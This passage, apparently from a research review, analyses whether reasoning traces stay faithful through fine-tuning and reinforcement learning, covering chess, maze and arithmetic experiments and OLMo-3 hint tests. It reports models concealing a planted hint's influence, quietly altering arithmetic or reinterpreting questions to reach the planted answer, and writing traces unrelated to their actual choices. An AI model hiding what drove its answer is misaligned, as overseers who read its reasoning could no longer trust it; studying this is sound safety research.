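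| SFT data | Trace quality before RL | Trace quality after RL | Legal moves after RL | Move rank after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small runs, 15 million tokens* | | | | |
| Another model's reasoning traces | 4.4 | 3.9 | 73% | 0.60 |
| Verbalised search | 4.4 | 2.3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Single moves | 4.6 | 2.1 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Lines | 4.2 | 2.4 | 85% | 0.63 |
| *Larger runs, 60 million tokens* | | | | |
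| Single moves with other data | 5.0 | 2.2 | 98% | 0.82 |
| Lines with other data | 4.9 | 5.1 | 93% | 0.75 |
| *Both larger sets in turn, 120 million tokens* | 5.1 | 4.8 | 98% | 0.83 |

The main finding comes from the larger runs, where the two models were almost equally good at picking the best of five moves (60% for the single-move model, 57% for the line model). RL badly degraded the single-move model's traces but left the line model's intact. Ratings for faithfulness alone, which the paper gives only as a chart, follow the same pattern.

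One trace from the single-move model received the lowest possible faithfulness rating. It begins with a possible king move to f2 for safety, followed by vague remarks about activating the rooks. A second reasoning section is empty, and the model then plays b2b3, a move that appears nowhere in the trace.

The two larger models had similar ratings before RL, 5.0 and 4.9, but finished at 2.2 and 5.1 respectively. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that trace quality after SFT predicts how well a model will play after RL. That may be true, but in this pair it did not predict trace quality after RL.

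The accuracy of the traces also did not track their quality. During RL, the share of moves mentioned by the single-move model that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, while trace quality fell sharply. The model made fewer false statements about the board, but what it said had less to do with the move it played.

The collapse makes sense if single-move SFT mainly improves direct answering. The model practises going straight from the board to a good move, so RL then puts little pressure on it to use a trace. Dionisopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that the model had strong hidden ability but was weak at putting its reasoning into words. They add that it may be rationalising a move it has "already decided", but this fits the results less well, because a good rationalisation of b2b3 would at least mention b2b3, and the judge would probably have rated it highly.

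The third larger run shows that single-move data doesn't always ruin the traces. That model trained on the single-move mixture and then the line mixture, and it had the best move rank and a trace quality of 4.8. The line data may have protected the traces, or the order of training may have mattered. The run also used twice as much SFT data, so its results don't separate these explanations.

### What would make training data meaningful?

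Both chess datasets, one of lines and one of single moves, contain only engine moves and no English explanation, so a line is no more readable than a single move. This makes it hard to summarise the chess result as meaningful reasoning beating bare answers. If lines are meaningful and single moves are not, the difference can't be due to prose or correctness.

The verbalised-search dataset is the obvious test because its traces make no false statements about the board and their conclusions follow from the search. A program built on the chess engine Stockfish picks candidate moves, follows the likely replies, evaluates the resulting positions and rejects bad options early. It then writes the search out in English, ending with the chosen move. Trace quality still fell from 4.4 to 2.3 during RL, about as much as it did for the model trained on single moves, and the model played worse than the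 one trained on another model's imperfect reasoning.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues blame the padding in the verbalised search. They fine-tuned a much smaller model on each dataset and measured the share of held-out tokens it predicted with a probability above 0.995. The share was 71% for the verbalised search, because the program draws its phrases from a fixed bank, compared with 24% for lines and 29% for single moves. So most of the English in the verbalised search was boilerplate that a student could memorise without understanding the position. This may explain why models trained on it played weakly, but it doesn't explain why lines and single moves differed in consistency, since their tokens were about equally predictable.

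The verbalised search may have another problem. The program prints an evaluation of each position, such as +605, but not the Stockfish calculation behind it. Comparing two evaluations is easy, but producing them is hard, and the text doesn't show how. A student can learn to write "this looks better for the opponent" and a number while only guessing at the number. Lines have some of the same weakness, since they don't explain why the engine chose a move.

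Each move in a line has to be legal in the position that the earlier moves created, so a student that predicts lines well must keep track of the board as it changes. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this gives the model a working picture of how the game unfolds. On that view, "meaningful" would mean that later tokens depend on earlier ones, as the steps of the task do. The running products in the parity task are similar, because writing each step requires computing it.

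The small runs don't support this plausible hypothesis. Training on lines without the wider mixture left trace quality at 2.4, barely above the 2.1 for single moves. That model also played trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, 64% of the time, so there may have been little to reason about. Training on ordinary reasoning traces left quality much higher, at 3.9, but so did training on short factual answers about the board, so the result doesn't favour prose.

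The larger mixtures included nearly all the team's datasets, including prose and verbalised search, so the successful model learned from both lines and written reasoning. Perhaps the model learns to follow a position from lines and to talk about one from prose, and must do both to produce consistent traces. Training on lines alone at the larger scale would help test this.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025), an earlier version of the study, credited multi-move data with the most faithful reasoning. That category included both lines and a second dataset, in which a language model explains in English how a sequence of engine moves will play out. The 2026 version credits only lines, and its appendix shows trace quality for the English explanations falling from 4.3 to 2.4. So presenting the same kind of content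 in prose did not keep trace quality from falling, at least in a small run. However, the explanations contained mistakes, such as a false claim that a player had fallen behind in material.

These results come from one base model and, as far as the paper indicates, one run of each recipe. The gap between 2.2 and 5.1 is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller gaps probably aren't.

### Why a consistent trace may still be unused

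The conference summary of the chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, explains "faithful" as "true to the final answer". That fairly describes what the judge measured. The measure is limited because a trace can be true to an answer that the model chose before writing the trace.

The limitation is built into the measure. If $s(q,t,a)$ is the judge's score for a question $q$, trace $t$ and answer $a$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities as before, the expected score is

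$$F = \sum_{t}\sum_{a} \pi(t \mid q)\,\pi(a \mid q,t)\,s(q,t,a)$$

Only traces that the model writes contribute to this sum. Suppose two models always write the same sound derivation of 12 and then answer 12. The first takes its answer from the derivation, while the second works it out directly from the question and would answer 12 regardless of the derivation. The judge is given identical text, so $F$ is the same for both. An adding-mistakes test would distinguish them, because if the derivation were altered to give 15, only the first model would change its answer to 15. Neither model would write the altered derivation on its own, so judging their ordinary output cannot reveal the difference.

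Line training could produce this kind of false reassurance. Every training line begins with the engine's preferred move and continues with what happens next, so the student practises choosing a move immediately and then describing its consequences. In RL, it could do the same inside its trace, settling on a move and then writing a line to support it. This reasoning would look excellent to a judge even if it had no influence on the choice. A student trained on single moves gets no such practice, so its traces might look worse without having any less influence on its moves.

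An experimenter could check this by editing the trace so that its line loses a queen, then seeing whether the model still plays the line's first move. Neither Dionisopoulos and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report such a test.

The chess judge has other weaknesses, even when used only to assess the text of a trace. It gave the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average of 6.3, higher than any of the trained models, although only 12% of the moves mentioned in that model's traces were legal. The researchers had told the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so the high score isn't a malfunction, but it shows that the rating has little to do with whether the reasoning could work. When two of the researchers rated traces blindly, the judge's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's ratings and 0.43 with the other's. That is good enough to detect a collapse like the one in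 the single-move model, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few tenths.

Low scores are still good evidence that a trace is unfaithful, so the single-move result is fairly strong evidence that RL can make a checkpoint's traces unfaithful even if they seemed decent before. The line result is much weaker evidence that a different checkpoint's traces stay faithful.

### A "faithful" warm start for questions about images

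Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Be Faithful When Response*, study models that answer questions about images. Such a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question or from common patterns in the dataset, and RL on answers alone may reward this guessing. To counter this, they use supervised fine-tuning before RL, on traces they have tested for dependence on the image and the reasoning.

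They began with 137,568 questions from six existing benchmarks on diagrams, charts, science and geometry. A model wrote a trace for each question, divided into units such as an observation from the image, a piece of outside knowledge, an intermediate inference and a final derivation. Discarding traces with wrong answers left 121,866. They then removed one unit at a time, gave the rest back to the model with the image and question, and kept a trace only if at least one removal made the answer wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, also had to give the trace full marks for visual grounding, causal structure, freedom from contradiction and faithfulness. After this filtering, 60,000 traces remained for SFT.

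This filter is better than most that developers describe, because it tests whether the answer depends on the trace, but it is still easy to pass. A trace passes even if only its last unit matters, and that unit may do little more than state the answer. A trace can also pass by chance. If an answer goes wrong in 5% of reruns regardless of what is removed, a trace with six units has about a 26% chance of passing the removal test without depending on any of them. The paper doesn't mention rerunning the complete trace to see how often the answer goes wrong when nothing is removed.

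The more important question is whether a student trained on filtered traces depends on its own traces. The paper's results don't answer this because they measure accuracy, although the paper sets out to examine whether the method improves "visual faithfulness" and its abstract reports that the method reduces visually unsupported reasoning.

| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Average accuracy without RL | Average accuracy with RL |
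|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 70.91 | 71.07 |
| 20,000 filtered traces | 79.00 | 79.51 |
| 40,000 filtered traces | 78.57 | 79.24 |
| 60,000 filtered traces | 78.93 | 79.42 |

SFT improved accuracy by about eight points, and RL added less than one point in every case. Tripling the number of traces made no real difference. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so much of the gain could come from practice on similar questions. No version was trained on unfiltered traces, so the table can't show whether filtering for faithfulness helped even with accuracy.

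The "Analysis of Reasoning Faithfulness" section covers only the reward during RL. When RL started from the original model, the reward rose slowly and levelled off at a fairly low value. When RL started from the model trained on 60,000 traces, the reward stayed low for a while, then rose sharply to a higher and steadier level. Gao and colleagues interpret this as RL activating what the model had learned from faithful traces. The slow start is odd for a model that was already eight points more accurate. The model may first have had to adjust to the answer format that the reward required, in which case the sharp rise would reflect formatting as much as reasoning.

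A reward computed from answers cannot measure whether the reasoning was faithful. Gao and colleagues' unit-removal procedure is a more suitable test. They could have applied it to new traces from the original model and from each fine-tuned model, before and after RL, with a set of unfiltered traces for comparison.

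## Experiments with wrong or meaningless traces

SFT on reasoning traces can make a model more accurate. To test whether the reasoning in the traces causes the improvement, researchers can corrupt the reasoning and train on the altered traces. In the best-known experiment of this kind, each problem was paired with a trace from a different problem, and accuracy mostly held up or improved.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

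In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they learned only mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and these figures come from its later journal version.

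The trace is a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next. For each cell $n$, it adds the number of steps taken to get there, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the steps remaining, $h(n)$. Here the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A\* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. Each log entry gives the operation ("create" or "close"), the cell's coordinates, $g$ and $h$.

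Because A\* has exact rules, a program can check whether a trace is valid by replaying it. The program rejects a trace that explores a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or leads to a path other than the one the model then gives.

For the swapped training set, the team kept the mazes and their correct paths but gave each maze another maze's trace. In a small made-up example in the same format, the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5), and the only other free cells are (1,2), (1,4) and (1,5).

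| | Correct trace | Swapped trace |
|---|---|---|
| Log | close 1 3 c0 c3; create 1 2 c1 c4; create 1 4 c1 c2; close 1 4 c1 c2; create 1 5 c2 c1; close 1 5 c2 c1; create 2 5 c3 c0; close 2 5 c3 c0 | close 6 2 c0 c2; create 5 2 c1 c1; close 5 2 c1 c1; create 4 2 c2 c0; close 4 2 c2 c0 |
| Path | (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5) | (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5) |

The swapped log is a proper search from (6,2) to (4,2) in a different maze, but every cell it visits is a wall in this one.

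The team trained on two kinds of maze and tested on several. Wilson mazes have corridors without loops, random-wall mazes have walls scattered over 30–50% of the grid, and caves have open chambers.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Accuracy on Wilson mazes | Accuracy on caves | Accuracy on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
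| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. When the models trained on correct traces found a correct path in the kind of maze they were trained on, the trace before it was valid about 97% of the time for Wilson mazes and 81% for random walls. The advantage of swapped traces on random walls recurred with different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%).

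A model trained on swapped traces has to get its path from the maze description, because the traces it was trained on have no relation to their mazes. Its trace looks like a search log but doesn't record a search of the maze it was given, so it is about as unfaithful as a trace can be.

The swapped traces still helped, since accuracy on Wilson mazes was only 10% without any trace. Perhaps writing a long trace gives the model more computation before it answers, or predicting thousands of log entries during training taught it how grids work. Removing the trace at test time would help distinguish these explanations, but Valmeekam and colleagues don't report doing so.

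### What reinforcement learning did to validity

The team then applied GRPO to these models, using 10,000 new mazes. They also applied it to models trained on smaller sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Validity here is the share of correct paths that follow a valid trace.

| Traces used in SFT | Accuracy before and after RL | Validity before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
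| Wilson, correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Wilson (small set), a quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Wilson (small set), half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Wilson (small set), three quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

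RL raised accuracy in every case but had no consistent effect on the validity of the traces. The results for the fully swapped models fit the zero-gradient argument well, since RL improved their answers without correcting their traces.

The results for the model trained on correct random-wall traces are more worrying. The share of all mazes on which it wrote both a valid trace and a correct path (accuracy multiplied by validity) rose from 46% to 54% halfway through RL, then fell to 39%. The share with a correct path after an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. RL therefore added correct paths with invalid traces and also made correct paths with valid traces less common.

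Across all the test mazes, the share of this model's traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The model may have learned to skip some "create" entries, which would produce this error in traces that could still lead to the goal. This is a guess, but it illustrates how strict the check is, since one missing entry invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens.

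The results from the partly swapped sets are the most relevant to cold starts. The same RL raised validity when a quarter of the traces were swapped and lowered it when half or more were. These appear to be single runs, and validity isn't faithfulness, but the results suggest that the mix of traces in SFT can determine whether RL makes traces more or less valid.

The mixed sets also complicate the main finding. Before RL, models trained on all-correct or all-swapped traces were more accurate than models trained on a mixture. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. But if a model trained on correct traces ignored their meaning, swapping a quarter of them should have done little harm. The lower accuracy may therefore mean that the model had been using the traces and could no longer rely on them.

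### Wrong traces in question answering

In an ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University, including most of the maze team, build a broader argument on these results. They argue that calling traces "thinking" gives users false confidence and leads researchers to study the wrong things. They propose treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. They recommend that people who need to trust an answer verify the answer itself.

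In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. Each trace names the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965–66. The correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make incorrect training traces, the researchers used a wrong question type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer. A Llama model trained on these traces cited a job at an air force college in February 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

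| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple deductions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
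| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

In this experiment, correct traces outperformed incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model, and incorrect traces did better in the other three. Kambhampati and colleagues nonetheless summarise it as one in which incorrect traces outperformed correct ones. In six of the seven comparisons, neither kind of trace improved on no trace by as much as four points, so making the traces wrong could not have removed much benefit. Traces made a large difference only for Qwen on MARCO, where correct ones were six points better.

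Training on incorrect traces also didn't reliably make the models incorrect. On CoTemp, models trained on them picked the right fact 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, they picked it more often than the models trained on correct traces did. Either pretraining partly overrode the bad examples or the scoring was lenient. Either way, the comparison is harder to interpret than the maze experiment.

In the same study, 100 people rated traces for the CoTemp questions, with 25 people seeing each of four kinds. On a five-point scale, the rule-based correct traces scored 4.86 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, and DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.31. For mental demand, R1's traces scored 4.65 and the rule-based traces scored 2.31. Yet fine-tuning on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the student models, and fine-tuning on the rule-based traces gave the lowest.

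This is good evidence that how legible a trace is need not match how useful it is to a student model. We can't infer anything about faithfulness from it, because the two questions labelled "faithfulness" were only about whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the passage.

### Structure and content in long traces

Researchers can damage a long mathematical trace in controlled ways, even though no program can replay one written in ordinary prose. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version of the traces and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

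| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| Other traces, all ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and its content hardly does, but this depends on what counts as content. A trace with a wrong sum still shows what to calculate and what to do with the result, whereas a step taken from another problem shows neither, even if every sentence in it is correct. Their "structure" therefore includes much of what a reader would call the meaning of an argument. Too much wrong content still does harm, since replacing every digit cut accuracy to 2.7%.

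The model trained on shuffled traces learned to imitate only the appearance of reasoning. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Its responses were longer than those of the model trained on intact traces, but its accuracy was no better than without fine-tuning.

Later work by a different group from the one that devised CIR supports the finding about wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained some models only on the 22,222 correct responses and others only on the 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several Qwen and Llama models, those trained on incorrect responses reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

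Yu, Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the training problems. It originally solved about 13% of them. After training only on wrong answers to those problems, it solved 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct answers, so it hadn't memorised the wrong answers. The researchers argue that models mainly learn behaviours, such as breaking a problem down and carrying a derivation through, and apply them to what they already know.

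Two other studies had similar results. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that training on 1,000 unfiltered traces worked better than training on only the 421 with correct answers, though the larger number of traces could explain much of the difference. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers can work better than correct human-written ones, perhaps because the model-written traces are closer to what the student model would write itself.

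These studies mostly cast doubt on filtering traces by their final answers. They don't show that meaningless traces work, because a response with a wrong answer is usually about the right problem, and many of its steps may be sound.

Some parts of a meaningful trace may matter much less than others. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut the middle out of each training trace. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. They also removed parts of existing traces and had a model answer again without further training. Removing the middle changed the answers least. A model can therefore depend on its trace while making little use of a large part of it.

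### What an invalid trace can still do

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows why a model may still use a trace that is invalid. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems. In one problem, the model must find how many organs a salt marsh has. The first steps of the correct trace give 18 ilea per manatee, then 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, then 21 salivary glands per manatee. The last steps add the glands and ilea per manatee and multiply the sum by the number of manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16 and the answer is 16 × 21 = 14. A program checks whether every step uses the right quantities.

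The team trained models on correct traces, on traces from other problems, and on traces with the tokens in their opening sentences shuffled. The training problems had up to 15 operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
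| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the swapped models had learned almost nothing useful about long problems. They did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace. The jumbled-trace models also never produced a valid trace, yet at 15 operations the 30% version was 50 percentage points more accurate than the models that wrote no trace. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain this, because swapped traces also provide extra computation. The readable later steps, and perhaps even the jumbled text, must have contained information the model used.

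Validity was therefore zero in both cases, but one kind of trace helped a great deal and the other was what Puduppully and colleagues call "pure ritual". Some errors also don't change the answer. In the salt marsh problem, using the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands would make the trace invalid, but both are 21, so the answer would still be right. When the model trained on correct traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time at 15 operations and 31.6% of the time at 23. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

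The odds form of Bayes' rule makes clear what an accuracy gain can and can't tell us. Let $U$ mean that a model uses the meaning of its trace, and $G$ that SFT on traces made it more accurate:

$$\frac{P(U \mid G)}{P(\text{not } U \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid U)}{P(G \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

The maze experiment shows that a gain can be just as likely when the model can't be using the meaning of the traces. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so observing a gain leaves the odds essentially unchanged and is not evidence for or against the model using the meaning. Two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so we can't infer from the success of the model trained on swapped traces how the other model reached its accuracy.

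An experimenter could test this by taking the model trained on correct traces, replacing its trace with one from another maze, and checking whether the path changes. Valmeekam and colleagues report no such test, but their error counts provide weaker evidence. When the Wilson model's trace followed all the rules of A\* and reached the goal, its path matched the trace about 84% of the time. This is consistent with a model that derives its path from the trace, but also with one that computes the path separately and usually gets both right.

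### From small models to pretrained ones

Models trained from scratch allow exact checks, and they have no earlier training that could affect the results. But nothing outside the experiment's training data has taught them to treat earlier text as informative. A pretrained model has learned from vast amounts of text in which later parts depend on earlier ones, so it may be more inclined to use a trace and more easily misled by a bad one.

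The maze team's test on a pretrained model supports this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on Wilson mazes, with A\* logs written out in English. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, accuracy was 78.2% without traces, 99.3% with correct ones and 76.6% with swapped ones. In caves, both kinds of trace made it worse, and swapped traces lowered accuracy more. Valmeekam and colleagues say these results are largely consistent with their main findings, because the model still did better with swapped traces than it had before fine-tuning. The comparison with no traces suggests nearly the opposite, since swapped traces added almost nothing, while correct ones helped on the long-corridor mazes, where every correct path also followed a valid trace.

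Li, Cao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model also got worse when its training traces were made of steps from other problems. Those traces jumped between problems, whereas each swapped maze trace was at least coherent in itself, so the two experiments aren't quite equivalent. Still, the claim that traces don't need to be meaningful is much weaker for pretrained models than for small models trained from scratch.

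In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues warn convincingly against assuming that traces explain answers. They accept that traces may be meaningful, but argue that any meaning may be accidental and that users can't rely on it. They are less convincing when they cite DeepSeek-R1 as a case where training on readable traces lowered accuracy, because the drop in its mathematics score did not last.

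The finding that RL raises accuracy without repairing the traces comes only from small maze models, because the studies of damaged traces in pretrained models stop after SFT. In practice, cold starts use traces that address the right problem and mostly reach correct answers, so the maze models trained on correct traces are the closer comparison. RL barely changed trace validity in one of these models and roughly halved it in the other.

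## Faithfulness tracked from checkpoint to checkpoint

The maze models could only solve mazes. Developers train far larger models on much more varied data, and some publish checkpoints from between training stages. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same test to see when the traces change. Because these studies don't vary the cold start, they are better at showing when a change happened than why.

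### OLMo-3 after each stage

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Arav Dhoot ran a hint test on four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3: the pretrained base model, the model after SFT on reasoning traces, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final model after RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the other.

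OLMo-3's SFT stage is a very large cold start. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 2.3 million traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a paper on Dhoot's experiment, identifies his model as the 32-billion-parameter version.

Dhoot used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, and ran each question 20 times per checkpoint. The base model answered every question correctly at least half the time without a hint. According to the paper, these were also the hardest 100 of the questions that all four checkpoints could answer, which probably raised the follow rates, since a model is more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure. Each prompt included a block of metadata with a planted wrong answer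 and a "success rate" of 0.73. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the trace hid the hint's influence. The concealment rate is the share of hint-following runs in which the trace hid that influence, the opposite of the disclosure rate.

| Checkpoint | How often it followed the hint | Concealment when it did | Change from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 run in 10 | Highest of the four | −0.08 |
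| After SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest | 0.43, the lowest | −0.11 |
| After DPO | Slightly less than after SFT | Above 0.5 | +0.02 |
| After RLVR | Lowest of the four | About the same as after DPO | −0.13 |

The last column presumably compares how often the model followed the hint when it wrote a trace with how often it did so when it had to answer immediately. Dhoot labels the column a difference in unfaithfulness, but a model can't conceal anything in a trace it doesn't write. If this reading is right, writing a trace made the model less likely to follow the hint at every stage except DPO, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

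The base model's high concealment rate is weak evidence of dishonesty. In 85% of its concealing runs, it rambled for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In 9% it gave the answer before the reasoning, and in 6% it wrote no reasoning. It also needed a different prompt, with three worked examples, because it hadn't learned to follow instructions. The fall in concealment at SFT is the largest change in the study, but it may mostly be because SFT taught the model to write an ordinary trace before answering.

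The later checkpoints are easier to compare with each other. After SFT, in 49% of cases the model worked out the correct answer, noticed the planted answer in the metadata, pointed out the mismatch and then gave the planted answer anyway. In 13% of cases it presented this as fatigue. After DPO, this open self-doubt disappeared. In 42% of cases the model quietly changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered the arithmetic until the planted answer came out. In 63%, including some of the same cases, it reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer became correct. Claude estimated these shares, and Dhoot found that they matched his own reading of the transcripts. CIR and SR could well miss doctored derivations like these.

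The RLVR checkpoint is harder to classify. In 72% of the cases where it followed the hint, it cited other metadata, such as the success rate, instead of the planted answer. The concealment rate at this stage therefore depends heavily on whether the judge counts that as disclosure.

Silent hint-following can also become less common overall even as the concealment rate rises. If the SFT model followed the hint in 19% of runs, it did so silently in about 8% of all runs (0.19 × 0.43). RLVR brought hint-following below the base model's rate of about 10%, so even with a concealment rate of 0.55, the model would silently follow the hint in less than 6% of all runs. Someone reading every trace would therefore miss fewer influenced answers after RLVR, but a larger share of them.

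Dhoot repeated the test on 60 questions from GPQA, with ten runs each, and found the same broad pattern with more noise. Both tests used hints that the model could copy, because the base model couldn't handle complex ones. The concealment rates probably don't carry over to harder tasks, since Dhoot had earlier replicated a finding by Emmons and colleagues that models write out their use of a hint when using it takes real computation.

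### Why the stages are hard to separate

Each OLMo-3 stage starts from the previous checkpoint and changes the training data along with the training method, so the rise in openness after SFT and the partial reversal after DPO may not be due to the methods themselves. The DPO result is the effect of one set of preference pairs on a model that had already imitated millions of traces. Different pairs might have made this model more open, and the same pairs might affect another model quite differently.

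*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies a related problem, models that silently override the task they were given. In one version of the training, with safety data removed, the measured gap was 8.7 percentage points after SFT and 20.2 after DPO. DPO therefore added 11.5 points, 1.3 times SFT's contribution. Dividing the two totals would give a misleading ratio of 2.3, because the total after DPO includes the 8.7 points already present after SFT. The increase may also be due to the preference data rather than to DPO as a method, since another algorithm might have learned the same thing from the same preferences. According to the paper, separating the two would take matched checkpoints trained with several algorithms on identical data.

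A change that appears at one stage can also have its cause in an earlier one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well checkpoints of the older OLMo-2-7B recall information from their context. Failures per 400 fell from 194 to 58 at SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. According to the paper, this doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation. SFT may only have taught the model to express something it had learned in pretraining, and the same could be true of OLMo-3's tendency to mention a hint.

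Another problem is that later training changes which runs count towards the concealment rate. Suppose the SFT model follows the hint in 380 of 2,000 runs and conceals this in 163 of them. Later training then teaches the model to keep its own answer in 80 of the runs where it had openly noticed the mismatch, and changes nothing else. The concealment rate rises from 43% (163 of 380) to 54% (163 of 300), although no trace has become less honest.

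Something like this may have happened. The SFT model often noted the mismatch but followed the hint anyway, while the RLVR model sometimes acknowledged the hint but didn't follow it. Dhoot calls the drop in hint-following at DPO marginal, though, so this probably explains only part of the rise at that stage. The doctored arithmetic looks like a real change in how the model writes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a different pattern in the same model family. It measured how much a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. This score rose through post-training for both the reasoning models and the ordinary instruction-following ones. Among the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, it was highest after an extended round of RLVR, at 34.3%. The two results are compatible, because explanations can become better guides to a model's behaviour in general while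 still leaving out a planted hint. But either study alone would give readers the wrong idea about what RLVR did to OLMo-3's faithfulness.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports a score for OLMo-3's instruction-following branch, which starts from the checkpoint trained on reasoning traces and goes through another round of SFT. The score fell below that of the starting checkpoint. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, this round has about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. So more SFT doesn't reliably improve explanations, and the content of the examples seems to matter. However, the new examples also came from different teacher models and included function calls, so the missing traces may not be what lowered the score.

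The OLMo-3 release includes several 7-billion-parameter models, called RL-Zero, that went straight from the base model to RL. Dhoot's study didn't include them. Running the hint test on these and on the models with a cold start would be a closer test because it would compare the two routes within one family, though the RL data would still differ.

### Does reinforcement learning improve disclosure for free?

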